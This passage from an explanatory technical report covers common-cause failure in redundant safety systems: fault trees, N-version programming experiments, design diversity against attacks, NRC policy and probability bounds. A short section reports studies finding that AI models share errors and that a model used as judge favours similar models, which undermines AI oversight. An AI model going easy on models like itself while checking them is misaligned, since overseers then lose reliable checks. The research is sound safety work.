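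*Failure Mechanism Traceability and Application in Human System Interface* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to information. It adapts STPA's four kinds of dangerous command to a module's output, which can be missing when the system needs it, arrive when it should not, come at the wrong time or have the wrong value.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, a converter turns a pressure sensor's signal into a number for a controller. If the number looks normal when the pressure is too high, the controller does not turn on the spray that would reduce the pressure. The tree needs an event for the wrong number but not for its cause, which could be a programming error or a hidden function. Chen and colleagues define these events for whole hardware modules because software may have hundreds of variables, and modelling each one would complicate the tree for no benefit.

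Even so, the cut sets multiply, as they do when an attacker has several routes to each component. If each of three modules has one hardware failure and can also misbehave in four ways, a single cut set made up of the three hardware failures becomes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cut sets. Blanchard and colleagues found 7.5 million cut sets when they let only the circuit breakers misbehave.

The analyst can keep the list shorter by giving each module a single extra event, "does the worst thing its hardware permits". For the shutdown system, call these events H₁ for channel A and H₂ for channel B. The top event becomes

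Top = V + (A + H₁) × (B + H₂) = V + AB + AH₂ + H₁B + H₁H₂

so there are now five minimal cut sets instead of two. But suppose that the channels also exchange data over a cable, and that either could use the cable to disable the other. Each channel then fails if either of them misbehaves:

Top = V + (A + H₁ + H₂) × (B + H₁ + H₂) = V + H₁ + H₂ + AB

The list is shorter again, but the system is less safe, because a hidden function in one channel can now defeat both. In a plant where many devices share a network, nearly every device can become a single point of failure, and the larger cut sets drop out because they are no longer minimal. The result may be correct, but it does little to help the owner decide which device to deal with first.

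The analyst also can't calculate a useful probability for the top event. Setting H₁ to 1 makes the top event certain, and clean tests provide no basis for a smaller value. The tree can still show the effect of changing the hardware. With the cable between the channels removed, neither H₁ nor H₂ is a cut set by itself, and each causes the top event only in combination with another event. But if the two channels are the same model, they probably have the same hidden function, which would make H₁ and H₂ a single event, and removing the cable would not be enough.

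This approach requires the analyst to know the hardware. That is easier than knowing everything the software can do, because an engineer can open a device and look. But the documents may omit a radio that the manufacturer has switched off, and the analyst would then leave it out of the tree.

The US rule on inverters now uses a similar principle. In a second notice in August 2026, the FCC limited the rule to foreign-made inverters that work in parallel with the grid and contain a component for remote communication, or are "designed, equipped, or configured to accept" one. The rule can therefore cover an inverter that has no radio but could accept one. Inverters that cannot connect to the grid are exempt because their failure has only local effects. Norman (2026) reports in *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks* that President Trump went further the same month and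 banned imports of inverters, transformers and other power equipment that could endanger the grid. The country of manufacture may affect how likely a hidden function is, but an American inverter with the same modem would have the same cut sets.

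## Does using different designs restore independence?

Identical channels share defects and hidden functions. An obvious remedy is to buy the second channel from another manufacturer, with different hardware and software. Engineers call this diversity. They hope the two channels will then fail independently, so the analyst can again multiply 0.001 by 0.001.

Software is a good test of whether different designs restore independence, because its failures come from design mistakes, which identical copies share. In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All N programs run on the same input, and a voter outputs the majority answer. Airbus used a pair of such programs to control the flaps of its A310, and Swedish railways used another pair to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

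### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. For every input, a program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

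All the students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had cleared of ambiguities. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

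Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. If they had failed independently, about 126 of the million inputs would have caused more than one program to fail. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. Two of the inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

Some pairs were much more dependent than others. The published counts include these four, each with one program from Virginia and one from California:

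| Programs | Failures of each | Joint failures expected if independent | Actual joint failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 1 and 17 | 2 and 269 | 0.0005 | 2 |

Programs 6 and 22 were close to independent. But program 20 failed every time program 8 did, so a system that needed only one of the two to work would have failed as often as program 8 alone.

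Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but sometimes goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between the points can be 0 degrees but forgot that it can also be 180. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

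Diversity still helped a great deal. Averaged over all possible groups of three programs, a majority vote failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 in a million. Voting therefore made the software about 17 times as reliable, whereas an analyst who assumed independence would have expected a factor of more than 600. The factor of 17 is an average, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

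### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, criticized the experiment for years, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly argued that the students had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. They also pointed out that nobody had shown that a more rigorous process reduces joint failures.

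The critics also had their own result, from a UCLA experiment with six flight-control programs. Among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, there was only one identical pair. But the experiment counted identical faults and did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. Later testing of the six programs found five more faults, two of which were identical. These numbers are tiny, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that ordinary testing mostly catches mistakes unique to one program and misses the shared ones.

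The objection about scale is harder to dismiss. None of the 27 programs had more than about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. The UCLA specification was ten times as long as theirs, at 64 pages, but partly because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. The voter compared intermediate results as well as final ones, so every program had to calculate the same things in the same order. In general, comparing more results leaves the programs less room to differ.

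One of the former students objected that the experiment counted a failure whenever a majority of programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed and a voter would have detected the disagreement. Whether this way of counting is fair depends on the top event. A railway can turn its signals red when its programs disagree, so a detected failure is safe, but an aircraft about to land may have no equivalent safe response.

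Repeating the test did more to settle the matter than these arguments did. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. On average, a single program failed on 0.6 percent of inputs and a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.02 percent, so voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of 30.

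### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically that we should not expect programs to fail independently, even when completely separate teams write them, because some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x, which measures how difficult that input is. The derivation has three steps:

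1. For one particular input x, two teams that work separately both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x).
2. The next input is random, so the probability that both programs fail on it is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.
3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

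The first term is what an analyst gets by multiplying the two failure probabilities. The second is the error in that estimate, which cannot be negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard and defeat a program with probability 0.1, while the rest never cause a failure. Each program fails once in 1,000 inputs. Both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000, instead of once in a million. The more the difficulty is concentrated in a few inputs, the worse the error becomes, although a single program always looks the same:

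| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a program fails on a hard input | Failures of one program per million inputs | Joint failures of two programs per million inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A failure of program A is evidence that the input was hard, so B is more likely to fail too. In the third row, B fails in one out of ten cases where A has failed. That amounts to a beta factor of 0.1, even though the two teams share no staff, tools or building. The coupling factor is the problem both teams are trying to solve. If the shutdown channels ran programs like these, and the programs caused all of the channels' failures, the system would fail 101 times per million demands instead of 2.

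Adding a third program helps less than it would if failures were independent. In the third row, all three programs fail on 10 inputs per million, whereas independence would imply one per billion. With majority voting, adding programs can even make failure more likely. If 60 percent of all programs fail on an input, a single program fails on it with probability 0.6, but a majority of three fails with probability 0.648.

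The formula describes an average over all the programs that teams might have written, so an owner can't use it to determine whether the two programs in a particular plant resemble programs 6 and 22 or programs 8 and 20.

### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Two teams might do better if they are made to work differently, for example with different programming languages or different ways of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A and θ_B, and

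P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

In practice this is a demanding condition. Suppose that there are two kinds of hard input, each making up 1 percent of the total, and that method A has trouble mostly with the first kind and method B mostly with the second. Each program still fails once in 1,000 inputs overall. The joint failures depend on how cleanly the weaknesses separate:

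| Share of each method's failures that fall on its own kind of hard input | Joint failures per million inputs |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 18 |
| 99.5% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even at 90 percent, the programs fail together 18 times as often as independent ones, because the other 98 percent of inputs are easy for both methods and this similarity outweighs the difference between them. The pair would fail together less often than independent programs only above 99.5 percent. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in another experiment, but that experiment was rather contrived, and detecting the correlation took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, more than any real project has.

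Using different methods is still good advice in many cases, because it usually lowers the covariance, even if not below zero. But if method B's programs fail much more often than method A's, two A programs can be safer than one of each.

Separation can also make shared mistakes harder to find, an effect the formulas leave out. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers. That communication helps them find mistakes in the requirements, which every version would otherwise share. Boeing used different processors instead.

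Testing can't establish independence at the reliability levels where it would be most valuable, because showing that joint failures are extremely rare takes as many failure-free tests of the pair as showing the same failure rate for a single channel. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

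### An attacker can pick the shared weakness

Diversity is appealing as a defense against attacks because an exploit for one product often does not work on another. The US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws, gives some support for this. In 18 years of entries for 11 operating systems, several combinations had few flaws in common. An owner who chooses the combination carefully can therefore avoid most known shared flaws.

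However, a small number of shared flaws is less reassuring than a small number of shared failures, because Eckhardt and Lee's formula weights each input by how often it occurs, while an attacker chooses the input. Programs 1 and 17 in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together on two inputs in a million. As redundant channels, they would be excellent against random inputs, but an attacker who knew one of those two inputs could make both fail. Protection against such an attacker depends on whether the two designs share any weakness, and the database lists only the flaws that somebody has found and published.

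Many shared weaknesses are also not software flaws. In Poland, what saved some of the operator computers was a different password, not different software.

Diversity is most useful where the attacker has to defeat every channel. In the earlier example, attacking both shutdown channels cost 45 because the attacker could reuse an exploit that cost 35 to develop. With two different designs, the attacker has to develop two exploits, and the cost rises to 80. But if one engineering workstation programs both channels, taking it over still costs 50, so the cost of the cheapest attack rises only from 45 to 50. The owner gets the full benefit only by giving each channel its own workstation.

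If one breach is enough for the attacker, a second design makes things worse. Either shutdown channel can order a shutdown, so someone who wants to interrupt power production needs to take over only one of them. Suppose that each design has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, independently of the other:

| Attacker's goal | Two channels of one design | Two different designs |
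| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent a shutdown (needs both channels) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Cause a needless shutdown (needs either channel) | 0.1 | 0.19 |

The same purchase makes one top event ten times less likely and the other almost twice as likely. The second row also applies to an attacker who wants to steal data or enter the rest of the network through a channel. Each additional product also brings its own suppliers, updates and maintenance staff.

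Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that the basic results from reliability also apply to security, including the need to question whether layers of defence are independent. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, by Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, adds the adversary's effort and the risk of a compromised supplier to the trade-off.

### What the NRC requires

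US nuclear regulators have never allowed plants to assume that redundant digital channels fail independently. The current policy goes back to SECY-93-087, a paper that NRC staff sent to the commissioners in April 1993. The commissioners approved it with changes that July. The NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022) summarises the policy.

Under the 1993 policy, an applicant had to suppose that a common-cause failure disables the digital system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and work out the consequences using realistic assumptions. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing that function or an adequate substitute function. The backup could be good-quality equipment without full safety qualification. The main control room also needed displays and manual controls that did not depend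 on the digital system.

In 2022 the NRC staff proposed an alternative that would let a plant do without a diverse backup if its PRA shows that a common-cause failure would add little risk, or if the applicant can show that other measures deal with it adequately. The commissioners approved this with changes on May 25, 2023. One change, recorded in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, lets applicants propose another approach to the manual controls if the plant would be as safe. The NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) announced the matching guidance for the staff who review applications.

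The new option uses probabilities, but the NRC holds that there is still too little experience to quantify how likely a digital common-cause failure is. This agrees with what Idaho National Laboratory found in the operating records. Applicants therefore have to use a deliberately high value for that probability. If the system is important to safety, they also can't argue that good design has made the failure improbable.

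The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected that this pushes applicants towards a probability of 1, which could distort the results when other parts of the PRA are also pessimistic. The NRC staff answered in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* that reviewers may accept a conservative value below 1 if it has a technical justification, but that the data do not support best estimates.

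The same document defines "diverse" as "unlikely to be subject to the same CCF" (common-cause failure). This is a better definition than "made by someone else", given that programs 8 and 20 came from different people at different universities. It also allows for defences other than a second version of the same thing, such as a watchdog. This is a timer, independent of the controller's software, that puts the equipment into its safe state if the software stops responding. This kind of watchdog would not detect a controller that keeps running but gives the wrong command.

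All of this concerns mistakes, and the full title of the 2024 guidance limits it to common-cause failure "due to latent design defects". A separate federal rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires plants to protect their important digital systems against cyber attack. Plants usually comply by following either the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 or the industry's NEI 08-09.

A backup may qualify as diverse because it is unlikely to contain the same defect as the main system, even if an attacker could reach both through the same maintenance laptop. Engineers choose the backup and security specialists review it, so both groups can miss this shared access unless they compare their findings.

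### Hidden common parts in diverse reactor controls

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is studying this problem for advanced reactors. *Advanced Reactor Safeguards & Security Cybersecurity Scenarios* (Hutton and De Peralta, 2025) presents attack scenarios for training exercises. One deals with weaknesses that diversity itself introduces, and another with the loss of the diverse backup system. The scenarios are fictional, so they provide no evidence of how often such attacks would succeed.

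In a follow-up project, *Use of AI/ML to Assess Cyber Vulnerabilities*, de Peralta and Hutton (2026) describe two ways that using different designs can help less than expected. One design may be weaker than the other, which gives the attacker an easier target. Or the two may look different but contain the same parts, since manufacturers buy chips and software libraries from many of the same suppliers.

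They illustrate the second problem with a result from computer science on the Byzantine generals problem. A system in which some units may send false and contradictory messages needs 3n + 1 units to tolerate n bad ones, so four sensors can tolerate one bad sensor. But if two of the four contain the same compromised chip, one attack corrupts both, and tolerating two bad sensors would take seven.

The project aims to find such common parts by having AI models compare bills of materials, which list the hardware and software components in each device. By April 2026, the laboratory had met with reactor developers and utilities and drafted confidentiality agreements, but it had no results yet. The main obstacle may be that vendors often treat these lists as trade secrets. Without the lists, even an expert can't tell whether two differently labeled products contain the same parts.

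### AI models as programmers and checkers

The high cost of writing every program several times has always limited N-version programming. AI models have largely removed that cost, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many AI-written programs for the same specification. Engineers can also have a second model check the first model's work. Both methods depend on the models making different mistakes.

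Eckhardt and Lee's theory applies directly to asking one language model for ten programs. This is like hiring ten teams with the same training, so each input is practically as difficult for one team as for any other. Using models from different companies is closer to Littlewood and Miller's case of different methods, but those models have learned from much of the same text.

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often language models make the same errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from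 different companies.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. Such a judge is therefore most lenient toward the models whose errors it is most likely to share.

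The 60 percent figure is the chance that two models agree when both are wrong, which determines whether a voter notices the error. It is not a beta factor, because it does not measure how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong. If they err independently, both are wrong on 1 percent of questions, and with 60 percent agreement a comparison misses an error on 0.6 percent. If they always err on the same questions, both are wrong on 10 percent, and the comparison misses an error on 6 percent. The measurements come from question-and-answer tests and hiring decisions. Control software can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two faulty programs may be less likely to produce the same wrong output.

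Littlewood and colleagues considered the variance of difficulty practically impossible to estimate for a new project, because nobody could afford enough independent versions. Cheap AI-written programs remove that obstacle. An engineer can now have several models write hundreds of versions, run them all on the same inputs and count how many versions fail on each input. This would show which inputs are hard for these models and how far their weaknesses overlap. The engineer still needs a trustworthy way to tell which answers are wrong. Knight and Leveson used a 28th program for this. If the reference answers come from another AI model, they may contain the same mistakes, and inputs on which every version fails would then look like the easiest ones.

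## What can still be concluded without assuming independence?

Using different designs for redundant parts makes them less likely to fail together, but an analyst rarely knows by how much. Most calculations assume independence anyway. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) calls independence "a standard assumption" because, it argues, the gates of the tree capture all the dependencies. But the gates capture only the dependencies the analyst knew about. An analyst can instead drop the assumption and accept a less precise answer.

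### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Suppose that the analyst knows only that each shutdown channel fails once in 1,000 demands. The probability that both fail must then lie between two limits:

max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit holds because the two channels cannot fail together more often than either one fails. The lower limit is above zero only if the two failure probabilities add up to more than 1, which forces the failures to overlap. For the shutdown channels, the limits are 0 and 0.001.

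These are the Fréchet bounds, which Maurice Fréchet published in 1935. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) explains them with two shapes inside a square of area 1. If the shapes have areas of 0.29 and 0.22, their overlap can have any area from 0 to 0.22, depending on where they lie. Assuming independence fixes the overlap at 0.29 × 0.22 = 0.0638.

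With the valve included, the shutdown system fails between 1 and 1,001 times per million demands. The usual answer of 2, which assumes independence, is near the bottom of that range.

A range this wide can still settle some decisions. If the owner can accept 2,000 failures per million demands, the system is good enough however the channels depend on each other. If the owner can accept only 0.5 per million, the system is not good enough, because the valve alone fails more often than that. The owner needs evidence about dependence only if the target falls within the range.

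Assuming independence also changes which improvements appear most useful. If failures are independent, adding a third identical channel makes it 1,000 times less likely that all the channels fail. Without that assumption, the upper limit stays at 0.001, because the third channel might fail whenever the other two do. Making one channel a tenth as likely to fail lowers the limit to 0.0001, but then doing the same to the other channel lowers it no further.

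The bounds still require a failure probability for each channel that includes failures caused by attacks. If an attacker takes over the engineering workstation in 1 of 10,000 demands, each channel fails with probability 0.0011 and the upper bound rises to the same value. Anyone who considers the probability of an attack unknowable therefore can't calculate the upper bound.

### How evidence narrows the range

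Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, calculate such ranges for a pressure tank, a standard example from the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook*:

| Dependence between failures | Probability that the tank system fails, in millionths |
| --- | --- |
| None | 29.5 to 40.5 |
| Partly known | 29.5 to 65.5 |
| Unknown | 25 to 190.5 |

(The first row is a range too, because they also entered the probability of each part's failure as a range.)

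Dropping the independence assumption raises the upper limit less than fivefold here, compared with 500-fold for the shutdown system, because nearly all of the 40.5 comes from two parts of the tank system that can each cause the failure alone. The analyst only has to add their probabilities. The other cut sets require a pressure switch to fail together with another part. If the failures are independent, that happens at most 0.03 times in a million, but if the dependence is unknown, it could happen as often as the switch fails, up to 150 times in a million.

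Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also ask whether the tank system meets a target of at most one failure in 10,000. They use probability distributions for some of the parts, so the answer is a probability. It is at least 0.969 if failures are independent and at least 0.88 if the dependence is partly known. If the dependence is unknown, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The confidence in the first answer therefore comes largely from assuming independence.

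To use partial knowledge, they describe the dependence between two events by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent events:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + ρ × √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

For the shutdown channels, this becomes 0.000001 + ρ × 0.000999. A correlation of 0.05 gives 51 joint failures in a million, the same as a beta factor of 0.05. For two identical parts that rarely fail, the two numbers are practically interchangeable, so an analyst who trusts a range of beta factors can use it as a range for ρ:

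| What the analyst knows about ρ | System failures per million demands |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 to 1,001 |
| Between 0 and 0.2 | 2 to 202 |
| Between 0.03 and 0.07, as in the Norwegian offshore handbook | 32 to 72 |

Tests can narrow the range too. If a crew tests both channels together 30,000 times and they never fail together, the probability of a joint failure is below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. The useful evidence comes from the roughly 30 tests in which channel A fails, because B works in all of them. As before, these results provide no evidence about deliberate attacks.

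For larger models, a computer has to search for the dependencies that give the highest and lowest possible results. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) does this for a model of disease inspections in imported animal herds. One version has 160,000 unknown joint probabilities, which the program can vary as long as the distribution of each input stays the same. Analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence gave narrower ranges. A fault tree can be harder, since 30 basic events can occur or not occur in over a billion combinations.

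### Counting causes instead of components

An owner may know that two controllers have the same password without knowing how often they fail together. The owner can then label each basic event with what its component depends on and work out the cut sets in terms of those labels.

Suppose that a heated tank has two cooling pumps and an emergency vent, each with its own digital controller. The tank ruptures only if both pumps stop and the vent stays shut, so there is one minimal cut set with three members. If each fails independently once in 1,000 demands, the tank ruptures once in a billion. The owner has been careful to buy from three suppliers and to use three passwords:

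| Controller | Flaw in supplier's product | Leaked password | Compromised network | Compromised update server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pump 1 | s₁ | p₁ | n₁ | u |
| Pump 2 | s₂ | p₂ | n₁ | u |
| Vent | s₃ | p₃ | n₂ | u |

Leaving random failures aside, suppose that any cause in a row is enough to disable that controller. The top event is then

rupture = (s₁ + p₁ + n₁ + u) × (s₂ + p₂ + n₁ + u) × (s₃ + p₃ + n₂ + u)

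and Boolean reduction gives

rupture = u + n₁ × (s₃ + p₃ + n₂) + (s₁ + p₁) × (s₂ + p₂) × (s₃ + p₃ + n₂)

The cut set of three components reduces to a single cause, the update server. If an attacker controls the server in 1 of 10,000 demands, the tank ruptures 100,000 times as often as calculated assuming independence. Three other cut sets have two causes each, and twelve have three.

If the owner gives the vent its own update server, the number of cut sets rises from 16 to 24, but each now contains at least two causes, so no single cause can produce the top event. The next step would be to put the pumps on separate networks and update servers.

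Engineers at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory automated this kind of search in the 1970s. *COMCAN* (Burdick, Marshall and Wilson, 1976) describes a program that takes the minimal cut sets of a finished fault tree and looks for anything all the members of a set share. The analyst lists the physical causes that could make each component fail, such as vibration, fire or corrosion, and can add its location, manufacturer and maintainer.

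In Burdick and colleagues' worked example, a cut set has five members. The program first checks impact and rules it out, because one member can withstand it. It then finds that grit could disable all five, that no barrier between them would keep it out, and that the same maintenance worker services them all. The owner could put up dustproof partitions and divide the maintenance between several people. Burdick and colleagues say that the main purpose is to find weak points, not to predict probabilities, and they call such cut sets only "candidates" for common-cause failure.

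A wall may stop an oil spill but not a fire, so the analyst draws a separate map of barriers for each cause. Some dependencies can't be mapped this way because no physical barrier can remove them. EG&G Idaho, which later ran the laboratory, defined such a dependency as a "common link". Examples include a shared energy source and shared maintenance instructions. A shared password or update server also fits this definition.

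The 1976 program could handle about 3,000 cut sets, and its successor, Idaho National Engineering Lab's *COMCAN II*, could handle cut sets with any number of members. Both searched for a single cause that could make every member of a cut set fail. Computing the cut sets in terms of the labels also finds those that need two causes, such as the pumps' network and the vent's password.

Computing speed is no longer a serious obstacle, but someone still has to assign the labels. This was the most time-consuming part of the analysis once the tree existed, according to *Automated Common Cause Analysis Using AUTOCC*, the manual for a program that prepared input for COMCAN II. Software inventories can now supply some labels automatically, as they did for the drone in SAFT-GT.

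The search finds only what somebody has recorded. In Poland, a column for passwords would have shown that controllers, relays and converters all had default passwords, but not that a wind farm's router had a second connection, which the attacker used to reach the heating plant. Similarly, a column for suppliers would not reveal that two of them buy the same chip.

Labels that are too broad cause the opposite problem, because almost every part of a plant shares something with other parts. Burdick and colleagues advise analysts to use the maintenance label only for parts that bad maintenance makes much more likely to fail, which excludes most pipes and vessels.

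### Putting numbers on shared causes

An analyst who is willing to estimate how often a shared cause occurs, and how often it disables each part, can put these estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each event has a table that gives its probability under each combination of its direct causes.

For the shutdown channels, suppose that the only shared cause is an attack on the engineering workstation, and that the attack disables each channel 90 percent of the time:

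| State of the workstation | Probability of this state | Probability that A fails | Probability that B fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Compromised | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The probability that both channels fail is the average over the two states:

0.9999 × 0.001 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.000082

or 82 in a million, compared with 1.2 if the analyst simply multiplied the two channels' failure probabilities.

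A fault tree with the attack as a basic event can give much the same total. The network is more useful after a failure, because its tables can also be used to infer causes from effects. If channel A fails, the probability that the workstation is compromised rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 8 percent, and the probability that B has failed too rises to 7.5 percent. If B has also failed, an attack is 99 percent likely. CERT Polska reasoned in a similar way about the heating plant's stopped turbine.

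The network still relies on an independence assumption. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 is correct only if, once the workstation is compromised, success against one channel has no bearing on success against the other. This matters little when the attack nearly always works. But suppose it works against a given channel only 10 percent of the time. The same calculation then gives a 1 percent chance that a compromised workstation disables both channels. If the channels run the same software, the attack probably works on both or neither, and the true figure is close to 10 percent. The analyst can correct this by adding "the attack works on this software" as another cause, but only if they think of it.

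The tables also require a lot of data. An event with k direct causes, each either present or absent, needs 2ᵏ probabilities. A controller with the four kinds of cause in the heated tank needs 16, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Analysts often reduce this to about one number per cause by giving each cause its own chance of producing the failure and assuming that the causes act independently, which is the assumption the network was meant to replace.

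For attacks, few of these numbers come from records, so an analyst can enter ranges instead. If the workstation is compromised between never and once in 1,000 demands, and the other values in the table stay the same, the channels fail together between 1 and 811 times in a million. A game-theoretic model could give a single value, but it would depend on what the analyst thinks the attacker wants.

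### Barriers that software cannot change

The owner can also change the plant so that the answer depends less on the unknown probabilities. In *Safety and Security Defense-in-Depth for Nuclear Power Plants*, Clark and Rowland (2021) distinguish preventing a successful attack from designing the plant so that its safety function survives one.

Suppose that the heated tank gets a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the pressure inside is high enough to push it open. Let r be the event that the valve sticks, with a probability of 0.01. The tank now ruptures only if the valve sticks as well:

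rupture = r × (u + n₁ × (s₃ + p₃ + n₂) + (s₁ + p₁) × (s₂ + p₂) × (s₃ + p₃ + n₂))

Each of the digital-only cut sets, which HAZCADS is designed to find, now also contains r and is therefore mixed. The probability of a mixed cut set cannot exceed that of its random failure, so the probability of a rupture is at most 0.01, however the digital causes depend on each other. This assumes that the attacker cannot affect the valve or see when it has stuck.

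Wright and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory follow the same logic. They propose adding cyber-informed engineering to six existing hazard analysis methods. This approach uses physical and engineering controls to limit the damage from a digital attack. When analysts consider an attack, they should use ordinary failure probabilities only for safeguards that a digital attacker cannot reach. Any other safeguard should get "no or low credit", however reliable it has been, because its record comes from years in which nobody was trying to disable it.

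The effect is easy to see in layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an upset by the probability that each protective layer fails. For a tank with three layers, the figures might be:

| Layer | Probability of failure in a random upset | Probability of failure in an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm and operator | 0.1 | 1 |
| Digital shutdown system | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mechanical relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 |
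| All three | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

In an attack, the plant has one layer of protection instead of three. An owner who removed the relief valve because the other two layers seemed sufficient would have no layer left. Wright and colleagues also advise analysts to look for dependencies between layers and for supply chain risks that could weaken those layers. None of the six methods they reviewed covers supply chains.

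Wright and colleagues warn that the probabilities of attacks used in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) may be misleading or unknowable, and that analysts should not discard a scenario only because it looks improbable. Analysts often drop scenarios that need several independent failures, although an attacker may be able to cause all of them. Wright and colleagues recommend tracing how information flows through the plant and combining physical safeguards with digital ones. They also want plants to repeat the analysis during operation, because attackers' abilities change after the design is finished. They offer this advice as a starting point.

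A mechanical barrier such as a relief valve needs inspection and maintenance, and it can open when it should not. An attacker who can raise the pressure can also deliberately make the valve open, which prevents a rupture but may release the contents of the tank and stop production. If the top event is such a release or a loss of production, the valve does not protect against it.

It also works only against the dangers its designers anticipated. A relief valve does nothing about a wrong mixture of chemicals, and it may be too small if an attacker turns every heater to full power at once. Clark and Rowland note that an attacker might start all of a nuclear plant's emergency cooling functions together, a case that PRAs do not consider. In many of the accidents that a reactor's designers plan for, passive structures are not enough to prevent core damage, so the plant still needs active equipment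 and operators.

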